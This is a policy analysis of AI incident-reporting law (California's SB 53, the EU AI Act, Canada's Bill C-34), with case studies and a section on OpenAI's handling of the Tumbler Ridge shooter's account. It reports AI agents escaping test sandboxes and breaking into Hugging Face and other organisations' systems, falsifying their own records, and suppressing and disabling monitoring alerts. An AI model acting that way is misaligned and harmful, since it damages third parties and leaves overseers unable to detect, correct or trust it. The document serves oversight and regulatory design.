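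The trigger also excludes deception that happens during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers run tests meant to make their models deceive them, and without the exclusion they might have to report the deception those tests produce. But a developer can argue about what an evaluation was designed to elicit.

SB 53's rules on safety frameworks are its closest equivalent to a duty to decide. A developer above the revenue threshold must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The state could therefore fine a large developer for ignoring its own procedure even if the incident turned out not to be reportable. But the developer writes the procedure, so it also decides how demanding the duty is.

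It is unclear whether a break-in that causes no physical damage counts as a serious incident under the EU AI Act. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that "property" in the Act's definition appears to mean physical objects. The Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines that treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and gives cyberattacks as an example. Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, but they still matter because only the Commission enforces these rules and it has said it will follow its own interpretation.

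### Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, several hundred of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that use AI models to carry out tasks with little human direction) left the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days. The agents got into five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and published a fuller account on 26 August.

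OpenAI also told the European AI Office about the incident, although the Institute for Law & AI doesn't give the date. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not think the incident met SB 53's reporting threshold.

That view is easy to understand for three of the four triggers, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The deception trigger is less clear. According to the Institute, some of the agents falsified the records of what they had done, and the test was about hacking, not deceiving OpenAI. Whether the incident was reportable may therefore have depended on whether it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

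OpenAI's description suggests that it might have. The company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But the attack arguably only revealed a risk that the models already posed. It is also unclear whether the internal model mainly responsible was a frontier model under the Act, because OpenAI has not published enough information to show how much computing power went into it. If it fell below the threshold, SB 53 would only have encouraged OpenAI to report its part in the attack.

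OpenAI probably owed the AI Office a report, at least on the Commission's reading. The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches that a company's model "directly or indirectly" led to, and an attack on another company by hundreds of agents, lasting more than two days, seems serious.

The AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the internal model was never meant for release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, during the incident. The Institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's role. The case for a compulsory report would have been much weaker if only unreleased models had taken part.

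### RubyGems, an Australian health portal and Anthropic

In May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to the Institute, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office.

The Institute suspects that legal uncertainty is at least part of the reason. A company could argue that the breach was not serious, or that it involved no model on the EU market. OpenAI may also have failed to notice in time. California alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had got out. Failing to notice would explain a late report, but not the lack of one after the episode became public.

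In June OpenAI's models gained access to non-public data on an Australian government health portal. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office. Stealing health records might violate fundamental rights, but the EU's definition covers only breaches of duties under EU law, which may not protect Australian patients. The main argument for reporting the incident is again that it was a serious cybersecurity breach.

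Anthropic announced in July that its Claude models had also left their test environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It is unclear whether Anthropic told the AI Office or California. Whether it owed the AI Office a report depends on how serious each breach was and which models were involved.

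None of these episodes is known to have injured anyone, so California's SB 53 could have required developers to report them only if the model deceived its developer. Breaking into someone else's computers does not in itself meet that test. The law therefore gives most weight to a model's conduct toward its developer and little to harm to third parties, unless that harm is physical or enormous.

A later discovery fits the deception trigger better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents did this by deception and outside a test designed to provoke it, the trigger would be met if their conduct also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

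Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported anything to California, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services has to produce anonymised totals each year, starting in January 2027. A total of zero would be as hard to interpret as an empty enforcement record, since nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents they considered.

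### Eighty losses of control and a lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, learned more by investigating than the state would have learned from the reports its law requires. He opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI then admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure of 80 is OpenAI's own count and that not all of the incidents were cyberattacks.

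Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing dangerous models without proper monitoring. He also accuses it of stonewalling his investigation by supplying mostly public material and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

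The lawsuit does not enforce a duty to report. Its two claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. Neither claim requires the state to prove that an incident met SB 53's definition. Proving that would have been awkward, because the state had already said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet it.

Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The court orders he is seeking probably matter more to OpenAI, because they could change how it tests its models and make it give up profits.

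The most specific allegations under SB 53 come from a watchdog, the Midas Project, and concern OpenAI's safety framework, not incident reports. In that framework, published in May, OpenAI committed to rating each new model from one to three in four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI published no such ratings for its next three major releases, in June, July and September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026), an article in Fortune.

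OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that policy includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may also have rated the models without publishing the results, but that would be a weak defence because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their framework assessments whenever they release a new model.

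A small nonprofit could make these allegations because OpenAI's promise and the reports on its models are public, much as anyone can see which clinical trials lack results. It could not have made similar allegations about unreported incidents. If the allegations are right, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million for three violations. Bonta does not appear to have brought a case over them, or any other case for penalties under SB 53.

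The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems and Hugging Face. It does not appear to have taken public action against OpenAI over either attack since then. This shows little about how it will treat the duty to report, because four months is a short time for a new regulator to investigate a disputed definition.

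### Attempts to change the rules

OpenAI was among the first to ask for a stricter law, although it had opposed SB 1047, a tougher California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In August it called for California to amend SB 53 to require companies to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The amendment would have covered the conduct in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI's wording does not specify whether companies must report such incidents.

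On 18 September, Governor Newsom of California gave state agencies two months to recommend changes to the law, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (*Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The order did not change what companies must report. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that some of the order's ideas, such as a "kill switch" for dangerous models, had been in an earlier bill that he vetoed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both that bill and the current law, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier one.

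The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists expanded incident reporting among them, alongside state safety standards, independent testing and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations need legislation. Newsom had suggested a special session of the legislature, but he leaves office in January 2027, so most of the work will probably fall to his successor. Until the law changes, it will remain doubtful whether California's developers must report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

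No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) noted in September. President Trump has rejected calls for new regulation. On 29 September he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

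Some members of Congress want to go much further. TheWrap's *Rob Bonta* mentions two bills, a ban on AI that is smarter than humans and the AI Kill Switch Act. Neither had become law by early December. Congress could also weaken the states' rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety.

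## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The laws on AI incidents cover what a developer's models do, but set no rule on when a developer must warn anyone about a dangerous user. In June 2025, OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police about a ChatGPT user who had written about gun violence, and the company decided not to. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at a school.

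OpenAI's decision was much like the ones that lawyers and accountants face, since it had information that the authorities lacked and applied its own test of whether to share it. The difference is that OpenAI would have been reporting to the police rather than a regulator, and the report would have led to questions for the user rather than for OpenAI.

### The decision in June 2025

The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18 at the time of the shooting. Over several days she described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the company's usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. About a dozen employees debated what to do. OpenAI banned the account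 but did not tell anyone outside the company.

The threshold for a referral was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to a spokesperson quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account.

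Requiring an imminent risk ruled out some of the most useful warnings. In June the attack was eight months away, so the risk was not literally imminent, but the police would have had that time to act on a referral. The ABA dropped the word "imminent" from its rule for lawyers in 2002.

Lawsuits over the shooting allege that an internal safety team recommended sending the chat logs to the police and that company leaders vetoed the recommendation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). They also claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

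It is also unclear how many employees wanted to call the police. The plaintiffs say that two people who reviewed the account recommended doing so, while the mother of one injured girl has put the number at 12. The Journal reported only that about a dozen took part in the debate. The plaintiffs are asking for OpenAI's internal records, which would probably settle the question.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family at home and six people at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, then herself. OpenAI's only action had been to ban her ChatGPT account, and it discovered that she had used a second one only after her name became public. Its system for detecting banned users who return had missed her.

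### A threshold that nobody outside could check

The Journal broke the story ten days after the shooting, and Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that "several months ago" OpenAI had brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and law enforcement and made its criteria more flexible. A user might now qualify for referral without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it under the revised protocol.

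Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed and got no answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI relaxed the criteria before the shooting, it could have reassessed the accounts it had recently banned. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March Solomon similarly asked Sam Altman, the chief executive, to have OpenAI reassess, for possible referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), every message it had flagged in the past year.

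In April Altman apologised to the town in a letter, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement to the account" (Gulf News, *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*). David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "grossly insufficient".

OpenAI's procedure resembled the accountants' duty to decide. Staff noticed a danger, discussed whether it justified alerting the authorities, and concluded that it did not. But the accountants' code is public, and a disciplinary body can ask for an auditor's file, whereas OpenAI wrote its own threshold and applied it in private. Canada's AI safety institute did not have access to the company's protocols until April 2026, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). No statute made OpenAI's silence a breach, so a regulator had nothing to enforce.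 The remaining question is whether negligence law required the company to act.

### Forty-one lawsuits

The mother of a badly injured 12-year-old sued in British Columbia in March, then dropped that case to join families suing in California. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026), their lawyers explained the move by pointing out that Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and that in British Columbia the families of wrongfully killed children can usually recover nothing. The families filed seven suits in April, and students and school staff filed another 30 on 2 September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

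British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI, Altman and related companies on 21 September, alleging negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product. They want compensation, including the cost of a new school, and court orders to prevent a repetition. They argue in the complaint that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*.

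The negligence claim faces a serious obstacle because American law does not generally require anyone to protect strangers from another person's violence. The main exception is for a defendant who has a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the victim, and *Tarasoff* applied that exception to therapists. To hold OpenAI liable for not calling the police, the plaintiffs will probably have to persuade a court that it had a similar relationship with Van Rootselaar.

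Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, made this argument in a filing of 29 October, writing that ChatGPT had played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That is plainly true, but it doesn't settle whether a court should extend the reasoning behind *Tarasoff* to a company whose staff have read a user's messages and found them alarming enough to ban her.

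Extending the duty to everyone who uses ChatGPT would be a large step, since OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and knows little about most of them. A court could more easily limit the duty to users whose chats the company's staff had reviewed, which would include Van Rootselaar.

Even then, the plaintiffs would have to show that the violence was foreseeable and that a warning would have prevented it. OpenAI says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school and that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three starting in November 2025, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). The province and the school district say that the full record contains more than 29,000 messages, so OpenAI's count may be incomplete. As for prevention, the police in the *Tarasoff* case received a warning but released the man after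 questioning him. The RCMP might have done more with eight months' notice, but a court can't assume so.

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games, and that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. These arguments fit the claims about the chatbot's replies better than the claim about the phone call.

By early December no court had ruled on whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning. The company has asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss all 41 suits. On 17 December she is due to hear its earlier request to move the litigation to British Columbia, where any damages would probably be much smaller. The province wants its case to stay in California partly because the chat logs and OpenAI's review records are in the United States, according to *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In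 US* (Capriel, 2026).

At the same hearing, the judge will consider a request from the Journal's publisher to unseal records. OpenAI wants the complete chat history kept secret and says releasing it could harm the RCMP's investigation. The province and the school district have proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts.

### What Bill C-34 would change

Soon after the shooting, Eby called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The federal government's main response so far is an online safety bill covering social media and chatbots. As introduced in June, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate both, but would not require chatbot companies to report dangerous users.

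| Step | What C-34 would require of a large chatbot company |
|---|---|
| Looking for dangerous conversations | Nothing |
| Responding when a user states an intention to kill or seriously injure someone | The chatbot must break off and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a person |
| Deciding whether to tell the police | Nothing, but the Commission must issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP |
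| Explaining its criteria for telling the police | A description in a published safety plan, if the company has any criteria |
| Counting the cases it refers | The number, in the same plan |
| Counting the cases it considers and doesn't refer | Nothing |

The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that somebody will kill or seriously injure another person. This is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's standard of a credible and imminent risk, and the bill doesn't mention imminence. Van Rootselaar's account might well have met the bill's threshold. But ignoring the guidelines would not in itself break the law, so on this point the bill would give companies official advice on using a permission to report.

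The published plans would have let outsiders object to OpenAI's threshold before the shooting, although companies may leave confidential information out of the public version. The plans would not have revealed the decision about this account. A plan listing 50 referrals would not show how many cases staff had considered.

The bill would also let employees of a regulated company write to the Commission confidentially, but only "a person in Canada" may do so. Nearly everyone who reviewed Van Rootselaar's account was based in California, according to the plaintiffs.

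The Commission could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher, and courts could impose larger fines for offences, according to Mondaq's *Canada Moves To Regulate Online Safety*. Those penalties would apply to duties such as publishing the plan. Another clause lets the government add requirements later through regulations that prescribe measures for users who express an intention to kill. It is unclear whether that power extends to compulsory police reports.

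British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or another (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

On 5 December the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Debate there has mostly been about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech. After committee, the bill must pass its remaining stages in the House and the Senate. The government expects to need 18 months to set up the Commission, according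 to Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, so the guidelines are unlikely to appear before the second half of 2028.

### Should AI companies have to report their users?

The Canadian law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes a general duty to report. He thinks it would push companies to watch their users more closely, that a low threshold would expose harmless people to police investigations, and that the same logic would apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He accepts that reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better than banning her, but would judge a company by whether it followed a sound process. He wants companies to publish their standards for reporting to the police and how many reports they make each year.

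False alarms can far outnumber real threats, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. The company's software flags 90 of the 100, but also one in every 100,000 of the others, or about 5,000 harmless people. Fewer than 2% of the people it flags are planning an attack. If human reviewers then refer 80% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones to the police, the police get 322 referrals, of which 72, or about 22%, concern a real plan.

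If the company feared a penalty for missing anyone, it might refer everyone the software flagged without relying on its reviewers' judgement. The police would learn of 18 more real plans but would have to sort through 4,750 more harmless people to find them. Lawyers for the families allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". If that was its reasoning, it was a poor excuse for ignoring a case that staff had already singled out, though the concern would be reasonable if the duty had a low threshold.

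Software that reacts to violent language is likely to flag some harmless users more than others, especially novelists, people with a mental illness who describe frightening thoughts, and people whose dialect or second language it misreads. A police visit is also more dangerous for some of these people than for others. C-34 would require the Commission to consider equality and privacy when writing its guidelines. But companies would report only how many cases they referred and in what circumstances, which may not be enough to reveal a bias.

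Some critics think even C-34 goes too far. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in The Epoch Times, argues that vague obligations and large fines would lead companies to monitor conversations and pass more of them to the police. The bill has no penalty for failing to report, which weakens the argument. Still, a cautious company might treat the guidelines as compulsory, much as banks file reports to protect themselves.

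Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, acknowledges many of the same problems but supports a narrow duty to report. In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, she writes that violence is hard to predict, even for clinicians, and that users often don't identify a target. But therapists must break strict promises of confidentiality to warn somebody, while American AI companies have much weaker confidentiality obligations. She would apply the duty only when a company's system had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case, starting with the most serious and credible threats.

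On the invented figures, that would limit the duty to the 322 cases that reviewers found convincing, which the police could probably handle. It would also have covered the case debated at OpenAI in June 2025, if a court or regulator, not the company, had the final say on what counts as credible. However, a company might monitor less to avoid knowing about threats, a weakness Lior recognises in duties of this kind. A chatbot company that stopped sending flagged accounts to human reviewers would never have to report, and C-34 would not require it to look.

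## An enforceable duty for AI developers

A developer can avoid reporting incidents under SB 53 by barely monitoring its models, because the law does not require developers to report incidents they have not noticed. When developers notice an incident, they largely decide for themselves whom to tell and when. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the breach of the government's health portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for a comment.

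A duty to report is enforceable only if a regulator can find out that a company withheld a report and prove that the report was required. The penalty must also exceed what the company would lose by reporting. Several groups have proposed ways to meet these conditions. The most detailed proposal for California is *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). California legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026.

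### Who should owe the duty

The company is the obvious choice to bear the duty, because it holds the logs, controls the tests and can pay a fine. SB 53 already puts the duty on companies, but only for incidents involving models above its computing threshold. LawAI proposes extending it to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including internal ones and those still in training. It expects more efficient training to soon produce models below the threshold that are stronger than today's best. The broader duty would have removed the doubt about whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack was covered. It would also bring in some reports about weak models, though these are less likely to break into other systems.

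Outsiders can't be sure which companies are frontier developers. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could name only two that were publicly known, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was known to be above the revenue threshold for fines. Anthropic and Google were missing, presumably because they had not published how much computing power they had used. The state could settle this easily by requiring every company that trains large models to declare each year whether it has crossed the computing power threshold. A public list of the companies that owe reports would help outsiders, as the clinical trials register does.

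The company should also name an officer who decides whether to report and signs the decision. Otherwise nobody may put together what different employees know. The time limit should still run from when the information reaches any employee able to understand it, as the CPSC's does, or the company could delay by not telling the officer. An officer who is personally liable may report everything to be safe, or may become a scapegoat for the chief executive. Limiting personal penalties to deliberate concealment, for which two Gree executives went to prison, would reduce both problems.

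A more ambitious idea is to put the duty on everyone who builds the models, as professions do through licences. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma argued in the Washington University Law Review that AI engineering should become a profession. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, would have to follow technical and ethical standards, and could lose their livelihood for malpractice after a hearing before a professional tribunal. Sharma thinks that governments lack the expertise to regulate design decisions and that people who sue technology companies rarely win. She also argues that a licensed engineer could refuse an order to build something faster than is safe, because obeying might be malpractice.

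AI engineers are not currently licensed, and no professional body independent of their employers can discipline them for hiding a danger. So nobody could enforce a duty copied from the lawyers' Rule 8.3. Sharma wants to create the missing institutions. Bryan Choi, whose work she discusses, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because their field is young and hasn't agreed on its standards. She replies that professionalisation would force the field to mature.

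That may be right about design, but licensing would probably do less for reporting. British Columbia's engineers are licensed and must report dangerous colleagues, yet their regulator receives only about two complaints of any kind a year per thousand registrants. Reporting worked in Illinois partly because cheated clients also complained, but an AI agent that escapes during an internal test has no client to complain. Many of the people qualified to sit on an AI tribunal would work for the accused engineer's employer or one of its few rivals. Building a profession would also take years, while California could amend SB 53 in 2027.

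The company should have the duty to report, the named officer should be accountable for it, and everyone else should be protected if they report, but not required to.

### What should trigger a report

LawAI's central recommendation is to replace most of SB 53's harm thresholds with events that a developer can observe.

| Event | When SB 53 requires a report | When LawAI would require one |
|---|---|---|
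| Someone steals, alters or gains access to unreleased model weights | If death or injury results | When it happens |
| A model gets round its developer's controls | If it injures someone, or if it does so by deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | When it happens |
| A model carries out a cyberattack on its own | If the harm is catastrophic or one of the other triggers applies | When it happens |
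| A model disrupts critical infrastructure | The same | When it happens |
| A near miss | Never, unless the deception trigger applies | When it happens |
| Anything else that the developer believes matters for public safety, public health or national security | Never | When the developer believes it |

LawAI would also add deaths, serious injuries and substantial property damage to which a model materially contributed, if they fall within the law's categories of catastrophic risk or result from using AI to automate AI research.

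With a list like this, a developer whose agent has broken into another company no longer has to estimate how much the chance of a disaster has risen. The regulator has to prove only that the break-in happened and that no report arrived, not that the developer's estimate was wrong.

But some of the listed events are broader than they look. A coding agent that edits a file it was told to leave alone has arguably bypassed its developer's controls. If a developer ran 10 million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 involved an incident this minor, it would have to file about 36,500 reports a year. The law could require a monthly table of minor cases and reserve individual reports for cases where an agent reaches somebody else's systems, disables monitoring or copies model weights. The line between the two groups would need occasional revision.

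Near misses need a similar line. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines them as events that could have caused harm but didn't, which is a broad category. A firewall that blocks an agent's attempt to reach the internet has worked, and such attempts may be common. But if the agent gets through the firewall and fails only because the server it wanted was down, that is worth reporting. A workable rule might require a report whenever the safeguard meant to stop the model fails and something else prevents the harm.

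GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026 by Zaheed Kara, also recommends compulsory reporting of near misses, and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. LawAI's suggestion for the EU is narrower and covers near misses that indicate a material increase in the risk a model poses. Applying that test would require the kind of judgement that LawAI's list for California is designed to avoid.

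The catch-all for other events in LawAI's list depends on what the developer believes. This is unusual, since the "reasonably supports" test for manufacturers exists so that a regulator can ignore what a company says it believed. LawAI reasons that a broad objective catch-all would leave developers guessing what a court might later think material, while a company knows its own opinion. But the state would have to prove that opinion, and a cautious company might avoid forming one. The catch-all would be close to a permission to report if it stood alone, but it seems acceptable as a supplement to a list of observable events, because the most serious incidents wouldn't depend on it.

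Any list of reportable harms will soon be incomplete. LawAI proposes letting the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) add categories by regulation, without a new law. Developers would then be less certain about what they must report, and the agency could add more than legislators intended.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* opposes this approach. It praises SB 53 for basing rules on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks and for leaving companies room to experiment. That argument was stronger before 2026. AI agents have since broken into several organisations, so a duty to report break-ins now addresses a demonstrated risk. The duty also doesn't prescribe how to build a model.

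The argument still has some force against stricter rules on design. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may lock in bad policies and rules made too late may leave people exposed. The report treats SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later rules, and recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 can hardly generate that evidence if it misses the main incidents of its first year.

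The governor's expert panel recommended a reporting deadline of 48 hours instead of SB 53's 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Nobody can fully explain an escape in two days, so the first report would have to be provisional. OpenAI admitted that in the Australian breach it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. A short deadline works only if a follow-up report is compulsory, but SB 53 makes amended reports optional.

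### Looking for incidents and recording silence

A wider list of reportable incidents gives a developer more reason not to look for them. LawAI would therefore require frontier developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Deciding what is reasonable again requires judgement, but the regulator could assess the procedures without waiting for an incident. It could, for example, check whether anybody reads the alerts, or plant a harmless simulated escape and see how long the company takes to notice.

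Developers also need to preserve the evidence. LawAI proposes that they keep it for five years, and GovAI's brief recommends that the law specify which data they must keep. Some of the roughly 1,200 agents involved in the Hugging Face incident falsified their own transcripts, so the law should require logs that agents can't alter. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to tell which agent did something. Without them, a company that finds strange traffic on its servers may never learn whom to ask. Keeping these records costs money, and logs of real users' chats would raise privacy problems that logs of internal tests mostly don't.

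None of this reveals the incidents that a company noticed and decided not to report. For those, the law could borrow from the accountants' code, under which auditors must write down what they considered and why they thought it was enough. A developer would keep a short record whenever somebody raised a possible incident and the company concluded that it owed no report. The record would give:

- what happened, and when staff learned of it
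- which triggers the company considered, and why it thought none applied
- who decided, and whether anyone disagreed

The state could read these records at any time. Suppose a developer decides not to report 200 events in a year, and 20 of those decisions are wrong. An inspector who reads 30 of the records at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake. Regulators have had a far lower chance of discovering mistakes by lawyers, accountants or manufacturers. The inspection would take perhaps a week's work.

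A dishonest company could leave an event out of its records. But if a victim or an employee revealed the event, the missing record would itself be a breach and easy to prove. The company also couldn't claim to have carefully considered whether to report the event.

The most serious drawback of keeping a record for inspectors is that it changes what people are willing to write. Staff may soften their descriptions, or lawyers may draft every entry. A company might also route the discussion through its lawyers and claim privilege. The law could limit that by requiring the record to include the facts and the decision but not the legal advice. DuPont's letter explaining why its chemical was "not reportable" shows that even a self-serving record can be useful to a regulator later. If the same rule had applied to dangerous users, OpenAI's debate over the Tumbler Ridge shooter would have left such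 a record, which might have settled the current dispute over how many employees wanted to call the police.

### Powers and penalties

A developer that reports an incident to California today has to give the date, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 doesn't authorise Cal OES to ask for anything more. LawAI proposes letting the agency compel records and testimony, tell the developer which questions to investigate, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish what it finds.

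Regulators need to follow up on disclosures because a company may not report enough. The European AI Office, for example, judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. In California, the attorney general had to use his general powers to subpoena the company.

Outside investigators could supply expertise that the state lacks, but developers currently choose them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's agreement. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The governor's panel suggested licensing auditors and considering whether the state should assign their work. GovAI's brief proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

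A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of developers from 2030, according to the California Assembly (2025), but the final law dropped this requirement. The state is now setting up a system for certifying independent verifiers and must publish the application criteria by May 2027.

The penalties are the weakest part of SB 53. If a report would cost a developer $5 million, perhaps because it would have to pause a test programme and delay a release, the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation can't outweigh that cost even when discovery is certain.

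| Chance that the state punishes silence | Average cost of silence under SB 53 | Penalty needed to outweigh a $5 million report |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million | $5 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $10 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $25 million |
| 5% | $50,000 | $100 million |

The cap looks somewhat more effective if a company hides many incidents. If one pause costs $5 million however many incidents the company reports, hiding six could lead to fines of up to $6 million. But the company would have to expect the state to find all six for the fines to exceed the cost of the pause. Reports under SB 53 are also confidential, so a company that worries about its reputation has less reason to avoid reporting.

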